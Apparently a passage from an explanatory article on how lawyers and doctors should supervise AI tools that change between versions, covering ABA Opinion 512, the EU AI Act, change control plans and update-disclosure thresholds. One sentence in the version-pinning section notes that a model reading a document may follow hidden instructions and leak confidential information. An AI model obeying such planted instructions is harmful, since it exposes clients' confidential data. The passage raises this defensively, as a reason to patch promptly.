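In the United States, the main national guidance for lawyers on AI is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It is advisory, because each state makes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what their particular AI tools can and can't do, and keep it up to date, but they don't have to become AI experts. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI and make sure their staff are trained. Lawyers generally can't bill clients for time spent learning a tool they use regularly, so the firm bears the cost of relearning it after an update.

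Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. She need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible as long as the tool stays the same between the test and the work. If the vendor changes the model in between, she may sincerely believe she has met the standard when the product she tested was a different one.

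The European Union's AI Act applies to all professions. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but it doesn't specify training hours or require an exam. Articles 14 and 26 add requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and some tools for judges, but generally not a law firm's research tool. Vendors must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

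An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission's original proposal would also have replaced the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments to encourage such training, so employers should check the amended Article 4 rather than rely on the 2024 text.

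The experiments give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In the spacecraft simulation, most students who received only a warning were unprepared for the first failure. An employer who wants to do more than satisfy the wording of the law would give staff practice with actual errors and then measure whether they catch new ones.

### What the count of false citations can't show

Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number is growing. This growth doesn't prove that lawyers' duties and training have failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the error rate is unknown. If the number of filings prepared with AI triples while the share of those filings with an invented case halves, the count still rises by 50%. It also rises when judges and opponents look harder.

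The count does not measure training either. Courts rarely record whether the person responsible had taken a course, and many of the cases in researcher Damien Charlotin's public database involve people who had no lawyer. The count also leaves out errors in which a tool misdescribed a real case, which are harder for a court to notice.

A proper study would compare filings by trained and untrained lawyers and check every citation, but it would need a very large sample. If one filing in 1,000 contained an invented case and training halved that rate, the formula for comparing two tools gives a sample of about 47,000 filings per group. Experiments with planted errors can be much smaller because the researchers decide how common the errors are.

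### Keeping a version fixed

A vendor can spare its users from having to relearn a tool by not changing it. Companies that build on a model through its developer interface can often request a particular dated version. The lawyer's vendor could do this for her, but she can't choose the version herself in a finished product. The vendor can also keep using that version only until the model's maker withdraws it.

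Even if the vendor keeps the same model, the tool's answers can change. The vendor still has to add new court decisions, or the tool will go on citing overruled cases, and each addition can alter what the search finds. But with the model unchanged, the lawyer would know that any change came from the search or the documents, which she can inspect by following the citations.

A firm that stays on one version of a tool also keeps that version's faults, including security faults. For example, a model that reads a document may follow instructions hidden in it and reveal confidential information. The firm should install a fix for such a fault at once, even if it hasn't finished testing the new version. Other improvements can wait, but whether they should depends on how much the firm uses the tool.

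Suppose the vendor updates the tool every two months and each update lowers its error rate by half a percentage point. The firm spends eight and a half hours testing each update before adopting it. If it tested and adopted only every third update, it would save 34 hours a year, but its error rate would be half a point higher on average. The table shows what the extra errors would cost if each wrong answer costs $600 and nobody checks the answers.

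| Unchecked answers per year | Extra wrong answers | Cost of the extra errors | Cost per hour of testing saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | $600 | $18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | $3,000 | $88 |
| 10,000 | 50 | $30,000 | $882 |

Skipping updates would suit the small office in the top row but be a mistake for the large firm in the bottom row. Yet the large firm is more likely to have the bargaining power to get a version that doesn't change. The calculation also assumes that every update improves the tool. If some updates make it worse at the firm's own work, waiting does less harm and could even prevent errors.

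Advance notice is a compromise between keeping a version fixed and changing it without warning. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is long enough for the lawyer to rerun her test set if she can use both versions during that time. A firm negotiating a contract should therefore ask for the date of any change and for access to both versions during the notice period. It should also ask for a change log that shows which part of the tool changed and gives test results by type of task.

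### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have tried to allow improvements while preventing untested changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its product. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the early version of this framework, in which the manufacturer stated what kinds of change it expected to make and how it would keep the product safe and effective. The FDA's December 2024 guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

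For example, a manufacturer of stroke-detection software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release the new version only if it still detects a stated share of strokes. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. These systems don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. They do need one after any change to their intended purpose, or after an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements.

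These rules require manufacturers to think about updates before making them. No rule requires this for most of the tools that lawyers, programmers and journalists use. But a regulator can approve a new version that behaves differently from the old one. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted changes still alter how people should rely on a system.

### Disclosing only the changes that matter

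Ferrario and Hatherley want vendors to tell users about some of these permitted changes. Users would stop reading the notices if vendors announced every change, but without any notices they would keep relying on habits that no longer fit. The proposal begins with a list of measures of whether a system works properly, such as its accuracy, its stability when conditions change, and how well people can oversee it. The vendor measures all of these when a customer starts using the system and again after each update.

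The vendor first checks whether the system is still at an acceptable level. If it isn't, a notice is not enough, and the vendor has to correct the system, return to the old version or have it reassessed. If it is, the vendor calculates the distance Δ between the original measurements, m(t₀), and the new ones, m(tᵢ), and informs users when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where ε is a threshold that depends on how people use the system. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of all the differences, ignoring whether they are rises or falls. The table applies this to an imaginary legal research tool with a threshold of 5 points.

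| Version | Federal questions wrong | State questions wrong | Questions refused | Distance from the original | Tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| First update | 9% | 21% | 5% | 2 | No |
| Second update | 6% | 24% | 5% | 8 | Yes |
| Third update | 6% | 24% | 5% | 8 | Yes |

If lawyers ask as many federal questions as state questions, the overall error rate is 15% in every row, so a vendor that announced only changes in overall accuracy would not disclose that the tool had become worse at state law. Comparing each version with the original also stops a vendor from avoiding notice by splitting a large change into small steps.

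The third update shows a weakness of using the original version as the baseline. The update changes nothing, but the rule still requires a notice because the tool remains 8 points from that version. A user who joined after the second update would also receive a notice about a version she never used. A vendor could avoid both problems by measuring change from the last version it told users about.

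The result also depends on what the vendor measures. In the earlier example with 50 questions, accuracy changed by only 2 points, so this rule would not reveal the 4 regressions. To catch them, the vendor would have to include the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with software that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. An update slightly improves the software's overall performance but changes its advice on transfers for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the doctors' screen with the date and the affected group, a summary one click away, and a full record for auditors. The banner would reach doctors who have no time to read a technical document. But in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues,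 people's trust rose when they read about a model update, so the banner should list the recommendations that may have become less reliable, not just announce a new model.

The hardest question is who chooses the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley say that no single method determines the right measures and thresholds, and that the choice must be justified in each case. Under their proposal, the provider takes documented responsibility for deciding that an update is too minor to announce, and others can review that decision later. But a provider that has to tell customers bad news has a reason to set the threshold high, and a review held after a patient is harmed cannot prevent that harm.

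A hospital or law firm knows better which changes matter to its work, but rarely has the resources to measure them. If each version were tested on 100 fresh questions of each kind, chance alone would move the two error rates in the table by about 8 points in total on average, so a threshold of 5 points would produce constant false alarms. Reliable small thresholds need thousands of graded answers, which in practice would have to come from the vendor. A professional body could set the threshold and the categories while the vendor runs the tests and lets outsiders audit them. This proposal is still theoretical, and nobody has tested whether such notices improve doctors' decisions.

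### Whether supervision is a fair demand

Critics of oversight rules think these rules ask individuals to do something that only vendors have the information to do. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies demand. In his view, the policies also make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift blame away from those who built or bought them. The lawyer in Ohio has a professional duty to understand her tool even though she can't see which model it runs on, what the vendor changed last week, or how often other customers have reported an error.

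Vendor testing can't replace the lawyer's own review, because the vendor doesn't know the case. It can measure how often the tool misstates employment law, but only the lawyer knows that her client's employee changed jobs in March, or that the client would rather settle than set a precedent. No vendor test would reveal that an answer is right in general but wrong for that client. Clients also need someone who is answerable for the advice, and lawyers would have less reason to read what they sign if they could blame the tool.

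Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of judgement. The vendor can best measure how often each version errs and report when that changes, while the professional is better able to decide whether a particular answer fits her case. A rule that holds her responsible for both should at least require the vendor to give her the information she needs to judge how often the tool errs.

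Ferrario and Hatherley describe what happens when no such rule exists. Four days after the update to the stroke software, a junior doctor wrongly keeps an elderly patient under observation instead of sending them to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The vendor can show that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the software, but neither can show that the doctor knew the advice for elderly patients had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the vendor issue a notice and that the hospital and its staff acknowledge it. That would create a useful record, but a doctor who taps "OK" on a banner during an emergency may not have understood it, and the record could then be used mainly to prove that the mistake was hers.

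How much blame a professional deserves depends partly on whether they could have found the error without the vendor's help. A lawyer who cites a real case for a point it doesn't support could have read the case, whichever version of the tool wrote the memo. But the doctor had minutes to decide, and nothing on her screen or in the patient's scan would have shown her that the software now treated people over 75 differently.
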